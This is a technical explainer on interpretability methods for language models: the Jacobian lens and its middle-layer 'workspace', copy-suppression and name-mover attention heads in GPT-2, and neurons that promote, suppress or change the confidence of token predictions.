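Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find such words, and describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens ranks tokens by how much a middle-layer vector would raise their scores, on average across many texts, at the current position and at later ones.

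### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose a researcher adds a small change $\delta$ to the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. Later layers respond to the change, so the final residual stream also changes, both at $t$ and at later positions $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the effect is roughly proportional to it:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

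The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit change in the $j$-th number of the middle-layer vector.

At the same position, the final vector is the middle-layer vector plus all later writes, so the Jacobian splits into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial (A_{k,t} + F_{k,t})}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

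The identity matrix $I$, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the direct effect of $\delta$, and the sum gives the indirect effect. At later positions the effect is only indirect, because attention has to carry the change there.

A Jacobian from a single prompt depends on how the model uses the information in that prompt. In the invented Dallas example, an early write added 2 to the logit of "Texas" directly and 4 to the logit of "Austin" indirectly, so a Jacobian from that prompt could rank "Austin" above "Texas". In other texts, the same information might lead to "Houston", "cowboys" or "Texas" itself. Averaging over many texts should dilute these particular uses and leave the word that the vector promotes most consistently.

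Gurnee and colleagues averaged over starting positions, the same and later target positions, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used to train language models:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

They then applied the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

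With $J_\ell = I$, the J-lens is the logit lens followed by a softmax, which doesn't change the ranking. The logit lens therefore includes only the direct effect at the current position, while the J-lens adds the average indirect effects. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token, called a "word direction" below.

Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank first in the J-lens when the vector makes the model more likely to output it eventually, even if it has almost no chance of coming next. A J-lens ranking is therefore not an intermediate token preference in the sense used so far. The margin equation describes next-token logits, so it does not apply to J-lens scores.

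The average is also less even than the formula suggests. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each position affects the final vector at each later one, and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of the strongest effects were on the same position or its near neighbours. Others involved a few unusual positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. The J-lens therefore mostly reflects what the model will say soon, plus the influence of those few positions. Using only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

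### Intermediate results and planned words

Gurnee and colleagues read 25 evenly spaced layers of each model and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 71 is 71 per cent of the way through. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. At the last position, 21, 42 and 49 all ranked low through the first third of the network and then rose together. The number 21 reached first place at around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

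The calculation requires this order, since 21 is the sum in the brackets and doubling it gives 42. Both numbers are necessary steps towards 49, not wrong answers that later layers corrected, but a count of replaced leaders would include them. When the researchers changed each number's representation at different layers, the answer changed at about the depths where the lens had ranked that number first.

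A middle-layer word can also be one that the model outputs later. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before the model had written any of it. At that point, "fight" was a candidate for a token several positions later, not for the next token.

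Some middle-layer words describe the prompt. In one example, a user wrote that they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a standard dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safe" and "safely". Before its training as an assistant, the same model showed only words such as "pain" and "feels" at that position, so later training can change which words lead in the middle layers even when the text is the same.

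The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary, so it showed "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To address this, Gurnee and colleagues collected passages leading up to each of about 12,700 common words and averaged the model's activations just before the word. The resulting directions recovered intermediate concepts about equally well whether their names were one token long or four, while the J-lens got much worse as names grew longer. But these directions sometimes pointed to the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

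A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together in the readout whether or not the model had connected the number to the animal.

### How the three lenses compare

On a prompt whose answer is "red", with Mars as the intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onwards.

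These prompts were chosen as illustrations, but a broader comparison gave a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model needs a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They checked whether each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for arithmetic, rhymes and prompts in other languages. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing in the two sets where they read the position just before a full stop or a line break.

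The comparison also helps explain why common words lead in early layers. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and its advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from its constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. If the tuned lenses that Gupta and colleagues used on Pythia and Llama behave the same way, the early lead of words such as "the" comes largely from the lens rather than the residual stream. This would also explain why rare tokens led when Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens instead. Because the models differ, confirming this would require checking the constants in those lenses.

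The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to find the steps that lead to an output, not the output itself. Its poor prediction also makes some tests of the lens hard to interpret.

An independent test on GPT-2 found that the logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. That result alone is consistent with the results from Claude. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five positions later, which is harder to explain because its average includes later positions. The test used at most 150 sequences to fit the lens and did not look for intermediate concepts, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens works in models this small or whether such models have much for it to find.

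The method carries over to at least one model outside Anthropic. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues) includes an invited response by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda replicated some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public.

### Thinking of one thing while writing another

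Copying tasks provide the clearest cases of words that are not candidates for the next token. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the J-lens at "ook", a piece of "crookedly". Some layers showed words for the activity, such as "thinking", "imagine" and "fruit". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. In the last layers, "edly", the next piece of text, ranked first.

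When the instruction was instead to work out 3² − 2, the readout at the same position went from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then "seven" and finally "edly". The model copied the sentence correctly, so the calculation did not appear in its output.

The switch to "edly" does not show that later layers erased "orange" or "seven", because they could have left the "orange" direction in place and added a much larger component in the "edly" direction.

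The researchers compared several versions of the prompt to see how far instructions control these words. They counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first at any layer and any position in the copied text. With no instruction and no mention of the concept, almost no trials were positive. When the prompt told the model to focus on the concept, a substantial share were positive, and the share was higher in larger models. Telling the model to ignore the concept gave a lower rate, but still well above zero.

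However, mentioning the concept in the prompt without any instruction raised its rate almost as much as telling the model to focus on it. Most of the difference between focusing and no instruction may therefore come from having the word in the prompt. Telling the model "Do not think about" the concept also left the rate at about the level of a bare mention. Telling the model the concept was irrelevant brought the rate well below that level, which is better evidence for control.

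The task also affects whether the J-lens shows information that the model has. In another experiment, the model continued text with a fixed line width. It broke the lines in about the right places, which requires keeping track of their length, but no number words appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked for the length of a line in the same passage, number words appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. If a word is absent from the J-lens readout, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

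### Where in the network these words appear

Readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise. They become meaningful at about 38 per cent of depth, and from about 92 per cent they mainly show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the band in between a workspace, by analogy with a theory of how the brain shares information among its parts. They located its edges with four statistics:

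| Statistic | Before about 38% | From about 38% to 92% | After about 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How far a few words stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same word leads at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the word directions cover | Small | Large | Larger still |

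The second row uses excess kurtosis, which is close to zero when scores look like random noise and high when a few are extreme. In the third row, a high value means that the readout stays on the same topic from one token to the next. The fourth row describes the lens more than any particular text. In early layers, the word directions occupy a small part of the available space, so the lens doesn't separate words well.

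The edges are less sharp than they appear from the numbers. The researchers sampled only some of the layers, and they note that the change was more gradual in some models. All four statistics also come from the J-lens, so the early readings may be noisy either because the early layers do not contain such words yet or because they contain them in a form that the lens cannot read.

An experiment that did not use the lens gives some evidence that the change is real. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings in varying proportions. At each layer, they measured whether the resulting vector was closer to the first country's vector or the second's. In early layers, the vector moved smoothly as the blend changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country's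 vector or the other's and switched abruptly at a certain proportion.

The model therefore seems to settle on one reading of an ambiguous word at about the depth where the J-lens starts to work, although the sharpening was spread over roughly layers 21 to 42. This result shows that early and middle layers treat the input differently, but not whether the early layers hold words that the J-lens misses.

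Yan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the poor early readings. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final-layer vectors that follow from a middle-layer vector $h$. The straight-line approximation with the smallest average squared error has the slope

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The J-lens uses the average derivative of $f$ instead. By Stein's lemma, this equals the best slope when $h$ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Otherwise, the gap between them is the covariance of $f(h)$ with $r(h)$, which measures how far the distribution of $h$ departs from a Gaussian at each point. In Qwen3-8B, this gap was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. Even the best slope leaves some error, because no straight line can reproduce a curved function, and this error was also largest in the early layers. Yan and colleagues conclude that these two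 errors explain why the lens fails there.

A simple case shows why the gap is not always a fault. Suppose activations fall into two clusters, one for texts about Texas and one for other texts, and the output differs between the clusters but is constant within each. A fitted line slopes steeply from one cluster to the other, so it links the Texas direction to everything that later layers tend to produce in texts about Texas, including "Austin". The average derivative is close to zero, because small changes within a cluster don't affect the output.

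The J-lens can therefore miss effects that appear only after a large change. For the same reason, it may avoid attributing to a vector conclusions that are computed only in later layers. The tuned lens, which is also fitted to outputs, does have that problem. Closeness to the best linear fit is therefore a poor test of whether a lens finds intermediate words, although it may still help explain why the earliest readings are so noisy.

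### How many words a layer holds

The lens gives every token a score, so a ranking alone doesn't show how many words are meaningfully present. To estimate this, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each middle-layer vector as a sum of a few word directions with positive weights. They stopped adding directions when another one improved the match no more than a random direction would. The median number of directions was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle band.

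At every layer, the word directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. The researchers also split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. The features that didn't match any small set of word directions mostly tracked syntax and formatting, such as the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, which suggests that much of the remaining variance does too. A small share of the variance can still matter a great deal, and swapping or removing word directions changes the model's answers on some tasks.

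The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache argue that 25 directions probably represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several tokens can describe the same object or scene. In the same collection, Butlin and colleagues worry that a count based on the vocabulary could also be too low, because it would leave out any concepts the model holds that have no token of their own.

In an experiment that supports the first point, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and checked which words ranked in the J-lens's top 25 at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. After just "shark", the readout already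 contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean".

A word near the top of the readout can therefore stand for a topic, so "whale" after "shark" need not mean that the model predicts "whale" next or that "whale" appeared earlier in the text. The experiment does not settle the second worry, because a list of ordinary words can't reveal concepts that the vocabulary lacks.

When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the readout within a few words. Each comma has its own residual stream, so the middle layers at a comma after the switch could have written only colours. In that case, later layers had no animals to erase.

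## Attention heads and neurons that raise or lower a token

A lens can show that one token has overtaken another, but not which part of the network changed their scores. Each block's output is the sum of the outputs of its attention heads or MLP neurons. Researchers can project these individual outputs onto a token's unembedding direction to see which raise the token's score and which lower it. Some heads and neurons have a consistent effect across many texts. The best understood is a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the scores of words the model is about to repeat.

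### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied head 7 of layer 10 (L10H7). Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so layer 10 is the second-to-last of the model's 12 layers.

Their main example is the unfinished saying "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers make "love" a leading candidate for the next token, although the saying ends with "war". L10H7 then lowers "love" in three steps:

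1. The residual stream at the last position, "and", contains a component in the direction of "love". The head computes its query from this vector, so the query reflects the prediction.
2. The query matches the key at the earlier position of "love", and the head attends there.
3. The head's output matrix turns what it finds there into a write that points against the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers that token's logit.

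If "war" was already close behind, it can take the lead without the head promoting it. This is erasure in the sense used above, but the erased token must already appear in the text.

To see whether this happens in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues removed the head and looked at the 5 per cent of positions where it had the largest effect. These positions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. All three steps were visible in 80 per cent of a sample of these positions. A token from the text was among the top ten predictions before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens the head lowered most.

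### Evidence from the head's weights

Two products of the head's weight matrices determine its behaviour. $W_{QK}$ sets how strongly one position attends to another, and $W_{OV}$ sets what the head writes after attending there. McDougall and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 Small's whole vocabulary without running the model on any text. They used the unembedding direction $u_a$ as a stand-in for "the model is predicting $a$", and the first MLP's output for token $b$, written $e_b$ here, as a stand-in for "$b$ appeared earlier":

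$$\text{attention score} = u_a^\top W_{QK}\, e_b, \qquad \text{change in logit of } c = u_c^\top W_{OV}\, e_b$$

If the head suppresses copying, a predicted token should attend most strongly to itself, so the score for a given $a$ should be highest when $b = a$. This was true of 95.72 per cent of tokens. Attending to a token should also lower that token, and for 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

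The head seems to respond to the predicted word rather than the current one. Because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, the attention result could also arise if the head simply attended to words that resemble the current one. The researchers tested this by replacing $u_a$, which represents the predicted word, with $e_a$, which represents the current word, and the match became much weaker.

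The results for the head's output also hold approximately on real text. In 78 per cent of cases where the head gave an earlier token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most. Sometimes the head lowered a closely related token more. In a passage about private prisons, for example, it attended to "prisons" and lowered "prison" the most.

### What the 76.9 per cent measures

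McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9 per cent of the head's effect. They measured this by reducing the head to the mechanism described above and testing how well the reduced version reproduced the original.

The head's write at any position is a weighted sum of contributions from earlier tokens. The reduced version keeps only the contributions from the 5 per cent of those tokens that the logit lens ranks as most likely to come next, and replaces the rest with averages. From each contribution it keeps only the part that lowers the source token itself. The researchers then compared the model's output distributions on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data:

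$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average KL divergence between the original output and the output with the reduced head. $\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}$ is the same quantity when an average replaces the head's whole direct effect. A result of 76.9 per cent therefore means that the reduced head disturbs the output 23.1 per cent as much as removing the head does, not that the head suppresses copying at 76.9 per cent of positions.

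The result depends on the measure. When the researchers compared absolute changes in the model's loss at each position, the reduced head preserved only 45 per cent of the effect. They also applied the reduction to the other heads in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but many of the others exceeded 50 per cent, so its score is partly due to the test being lenient.

### Heads that raise and lower the right name

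Researchers had found L10H7 before they knew its general role. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across such prompts, the right name leads the repeated name by an average margin of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and has an average probability of 49 per cent.

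They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads mark "John" as repeated. Others use this information at the last position to steer attention away from "John". Three "name movers" (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, with the layer number first) then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. In a test on names in general, each name mover ranked the name it attended to among its top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

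Two "negative name movers", heads 10.7 (L10H7) and 11.10, also attend to names but write in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct effect by replacing its output in the original run with its output from a sentence with three unrelated names, while holding the other heads fixed. The margin fell when the head was a name mover and rose when it was a negative name mover.

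They also measured the margin after removing heads from the circuit, with every head outside the circuit replaced by its average:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Margin of the right name |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Name mover 9.9 | 2.26 |
| Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 |
| Name movers 9.9, 10.0 and 9.6 | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover 11.10 | 3.13 |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both negative name movers | 4.07 |

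Together, the two negative heads lower the right answer's margin by about 1.45. The first two name movers appear to add only 0.71, and removing the third slightly increases the margin. These differences understate the name movers' contribution in a normal run, because other heads change their outputs when a name mover is missing. The paper's main text implies a different margin for the complete circuit, about 3.10, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the individual values.

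Copy suppression explains why the negative heads lower the right answer. Once the name movers have promoted "Mary", L10H7 lowers it because it is a predicted token that already appears in the text, like "love" in the saying. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers' output controls this response. A name mover therefore raises "Mary" directly and lowers it indirectly through L10H7, but the indirect effect is too small to change the answer.

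The same explanation covers a third behaviour, in which some heads lower the token that would continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. Across the GPT-2, Pythia and other small models that McDougall and colleagues tested, the heads that did this most strongly also tended to lower the correct name in Wang's task. A researcher who studied only one of these tasks might have concluded that the heads were specific to it.

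### Why lowering right answers can reduce the loss

Training rewards a model for giving the actual next token a high probability. The loss at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is that token's probability, so a confident mistake costs far more than a slightly hesitant correct answer. If $q_a$ is how often token $a$ really comes next in some kind of context, the average loss changes with the token's logit $z_a$ as follows:

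$$\frac{\partial\, \overline{\text{loss}}}{\partial z_a} = p_a - q_a$$

When the model gives a token a higher probability than its actual frequency, lowering the logit slightly therefore reduces the average loss.

For example, suppose earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 0.99, but the word is right only 90 per cent of the time. If there is only one alternative, the loss is 0.01 when the word is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.47. If a later head reduces the logit margin by 2.4, the probability drops to 0.90. The loss rises to 0.11 when the word is right and falls to 2.30 when it is wrong. The head therefore makes nine out of ten predictions worse but lowers the average loss to 0.33, and the repeated word still ranks first.

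In Wang's task the copied name is always right, so the negative heads only hurt performance there. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge on other text, and McDougall and colleagues later found some support for this. Most heads make GPT-2 Small's output distribution more concentrated and the model more overconfident, but L10H7 reduces both, more than any other head. One sentence in their paper reverses the direction of the effect on overconfidence, but it conflicts with their chart.

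The head's effect on calibration doesn't establish why it developed. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that earlier heads learn to copy words too readily and that suppression forms in response. If so, copying should appear before suppression during training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports this order in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It identified the head in each finished model that most lowered a repeated name, then traced it back through training. These heads help with Wang's task by lowering the wrong name, so they may not work the same way as L10H7.

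*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a case that fits the theory less well. In its small models, a suppressing head attends to the same tokens as a copying head. Because the two run in parallel, the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output, so it can't be responding to a particular mistake. It slightly adjusts that output, which could still improve calibration on average.

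### Neurons that promote or suppress sets of tokens

Each MLP neuron has a fixed output vector $v_i$, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's activation $m_i$ and adds to the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, this adds $m_i\,(u_a \cdot v_i)$ to the logit of token $a$, where $u_a$ is the token's unembedding vector. Since $u_a \cdot v_i$ is the same for every text, it ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the neuron can promote each token. The activation varies with the text and scales these effects.

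Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 Small. One neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted units and quantities such as "kg", "percent" and "pounds". The students matched 37 per cent of the top tokens to a pattern, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors. The remaining tokens may belong to patterns that people find hard to recognise without context.

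To test whether such neurons affect what the model writes, they picked ten that promote words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at a high value. On prompts that tend to produce abusive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the output when held at a high activation, but not how much they contribute at their usual activations.

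Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, replaced manual inspection with statistics. For each neuron, they calculated the effect of its output vector on every token in the vocabulary and examined how these effects were distributed:

| Type | Shape of the distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | High kurtosis, positive skew: a few tokens rise sharply | Raises years from 1700 to 2050 |
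| Suppression neuron | High kurtosis, negative skew: a few tokens fall sharply | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition neuron | High variance: most tokens move one way or the other | Raises tokens that start with a space and lowers the rest |

They applied these criteria to five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, and suppression neurons suddenly became much more common in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

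Suppression by neurons in late layers qualifies the earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that MLPs mostly promote tokens. A neuron that lowers years is active far more often when the next token really is a year, which suggests that the suppression does not serve to remove bad candidates. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues propose that suppression neurons respond when a type of token is plausible but not certain, and that several such neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate. That would make them the MLP counterpart of the attention head L10H7. The evidence for these neuron types comes from weights and activations, and removing the neurons would test the proposal more directly.

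### Neurons that change confidence

Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence through the final normalisation. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues noticed one in GPT-2 Medium because it had very large weights but almost no effect on the logits. Training penalises large weights, so the neuron was probably useful in some other way. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation scale rose sharply and the output became more uncertain, while the rank of the actual next token stayed mostly the same.

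Stolfo and colleagues made this combination into a criterion. A last-layer neuron qualifies if its output vector $v$ is long and the following quantity is small:

$$\text{LogitVar}(v) = \text{Var}_a\left(\frac{u_a \cdot v}{\lVert u_a\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

The variance is over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary. When it is small, the neuron adds almost the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged unless the scale also changes.

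To confirm the route, they replaced a neuron's activation with its average, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the loss changed by about the same amount both times. For six entropy neurons, the loss changed much less with the scale fixed, and for some of them most of the effect disappeared.

One of these neurons, number 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer, is most active when the text repeats itself. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100 tokens twice in a row. When they kept the neuron's activation during the second copy from rising above its average during the first, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70 per cent. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. After "Mes", for example, the model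 strongly but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss. Copy suppression has the same benefit, but it lowers the logit of one token, whereas this neuron shrinks the gaps between all the logits.

Token frequency neurons, a different group, change confidence through the logits themselves. Each one raises or lowers every token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Stolfo and colleagues identified them by removing each neuron, restoring the logits along this frequency direction, and measuring how much of the neuron's effect went away. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers common tokens, which brings the output closer to overall token frequencies because the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

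Baroni and colleagues independently tested entropy neurons. When they removed the three strongest from GPT-2 Medium, the entropy changed much more than the loss. They also retrained the model to work without LayerNorm, through which these neurons act. The retrained model was overconfident, but losing the neurons' effect doesn't fully explain why. Removing the three neurons from an ordinary model gave it the same entropy as the retrained one, but their losses still differed by about 2 per cent.

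### How often a mechanism decides the output

Weights can show what a head or neuron does with a given input, but not how often that input occurs, how strongly the component responds, or whether its output is large enough to change the leading token. The 95.72 per cent result for L10H7, for example, is a share of the vocabulary, not of positions in real text. McDougall and colleagues say that they can't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

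Removing L10H7's direct effect raised GPT-2 Small's average loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03, and removing only its indirect effects raised it by 0.0016. A head can therefore have a clear mechanism that covers nearly the whole vocabulary and still change the average loss by only a third of a per cent. Positive and negative effects also partly cancel in the average, since the head made the loss worse at almost as many positions as it improved. These figures don't measure how often the head changes the top token.

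Labelling neurons by their weights is less certain in newer architectures. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) finds prediction and suppression neurons in OLMo-7B, again in the last layers. Each neuron in this model multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive. A negative activation flips the sign of the neuron's output, so a neuron whose output weights appear to suppress certain tokens can promote them instead.

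Looped models run the same block of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the models it examined have their prediction and suppression neurons in a final section that runs only once. In one, Ouro, such neurons also occur in the repeated block. Their weights are identical on every pass, so classifying them by weight doesn't identify the pass on which they affect the prediction.

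### Results from newer models

Most of the detailed work above concerns GPT-2, and copy suppression is weaker in the larger models that McDougall and colleagues examined. The Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters have heads that lower predicted repeats, but each head has a much smaller effect than L10H7. In Wang's task, these models had no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the work among them.

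Gemma 3 12B provides the strongest recent evidence that particular heads lower a leading answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used 1,540 pairs of original and negated prompts for which the model correctly changed its answer. It replaced the outputs of five selected heads at the last position of the negated prompts with their values from the original prompts. This shifted the normalised gap between the two answers back towards the original by 21.4 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for random sets of heads from the same layers. In Gemma 3 4B the contrast was weaker, with a shift of 29.5 per cent for the selected heads and 12.0 per cent for random ones.

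For one of the five heads, the researchers restored only what it had collected from the answer's own tokens in the prompt. The original answer's log-probability rose by 0.129 nats, and the alternative's fell by 0.028. The head therefore attends to an answer in the text and lowers it, much as L10H7 does. The experiment doesn't show whether an earlier prediction of that answer causes the head to attend to it, which defines copy suppression.

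Negation also shows that suppression may contribute less to a change of answer than redirection does. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examined the outputs of middle-layer attention blocks when a prompt negates a concept such as "Europe". Some outputs lowered "Europeans" and "european", most often at layer 14, but more of them built up a representation of the negated concept, which later layers turned into the new answer.

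Researchers can't always find a component responsible for a drop in a token's score. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the suspicion that MLPs in layers 28 to 35 suppress an answer. It patched each MLP's output at the last position and found no single layer with an effect of the expected size. The MLPs that mattered most, in layers 27, 28 and 31, reinforced the answer that attention had already written. Testing one layer at a time could miss suppression that is spread thinly over several layers.

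Removal experiments have also found entropy neurons in newer models. *INTRYGUE* (2026), which studies how uncertain models are when they answer from supplied documents, replaced the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages. This made the output consistently more confident. Replacing those of 50 random neurons from the same layer in the same way had almost no effect.

However, entropy neurons can change the model's answer as well as its confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested models on questions where the supplied text contradicts what they learned in training. Removing entropy neurons moved some answers towards copying the text. The paper's score for this shift was 6.2 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 2 to 3.3 per cent in Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. In Phi-1.5, the overall number of changed answers was in the top 1 per cent of results from 100 random sets of neurons.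 Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, where a change of scale alone can't alter which token leads. Its changed answers probably come from the small part of these neurons' writes that does reach the logits, which may be enough when two answers are nearly tied.

Entropy neurons also do not explain why base models differ in confidence from the same models after further training as assistants. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the two versions, selecting as entropy neurons the ten with the lowest LogitVar among the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights. Both versions had mostly the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. Since the comparison covers only weights, the neurons could still be more or less active after the extra training.

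## Do neighbouring layers cancel each other's writes?

Copy suppression lowers a specific token that the model already predicts. Some later layers also cancel earlier writes regardless of which tokens those writes promote. In many models, each layer's write partly opposes that of the layer just before it, and researchers disagree about whether this shows the model rejecting candidate tokens.

### Six heads that erase an earlier head's write

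The clearest case of erasure comes from GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the write of one attention head, L0H2 (head 2 of layer 0, the first layer), through the rest of the network. They measured how much of it was left with a projection ratio:

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

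Here $b$ is the head's write and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the whole write is still there, and 0 means it is gone. If $a$ is instead the write of another component, a ratio of −0.3 means the component removes 30 per cent of $b$.

On 300 samples of training text, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of that block's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of its write. In the middle half of cases they removed between 70 and 113 per cent, so they sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

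To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's write from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so the erasure depends on these heads reading the write. Components after layer 2 still removed some of the write in this run.

Elhage and colleagues had predicted that some components might clear old writes from the residual stream to make room for new ones, because a model has far more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. The GELU-4L experiment fits that idea, although it did not identify what the layers in between use L0H2's write for.

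### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores each write as if it reached the output unchanged. If L0H2 adds 2 to a margin and the six heads subtract 1.8, the contributions still sum to the right total. But a table of contributions would list L0H2 as strong support for a token and the six heads as strong opposition, even though together they raise the margin by only 0.2.

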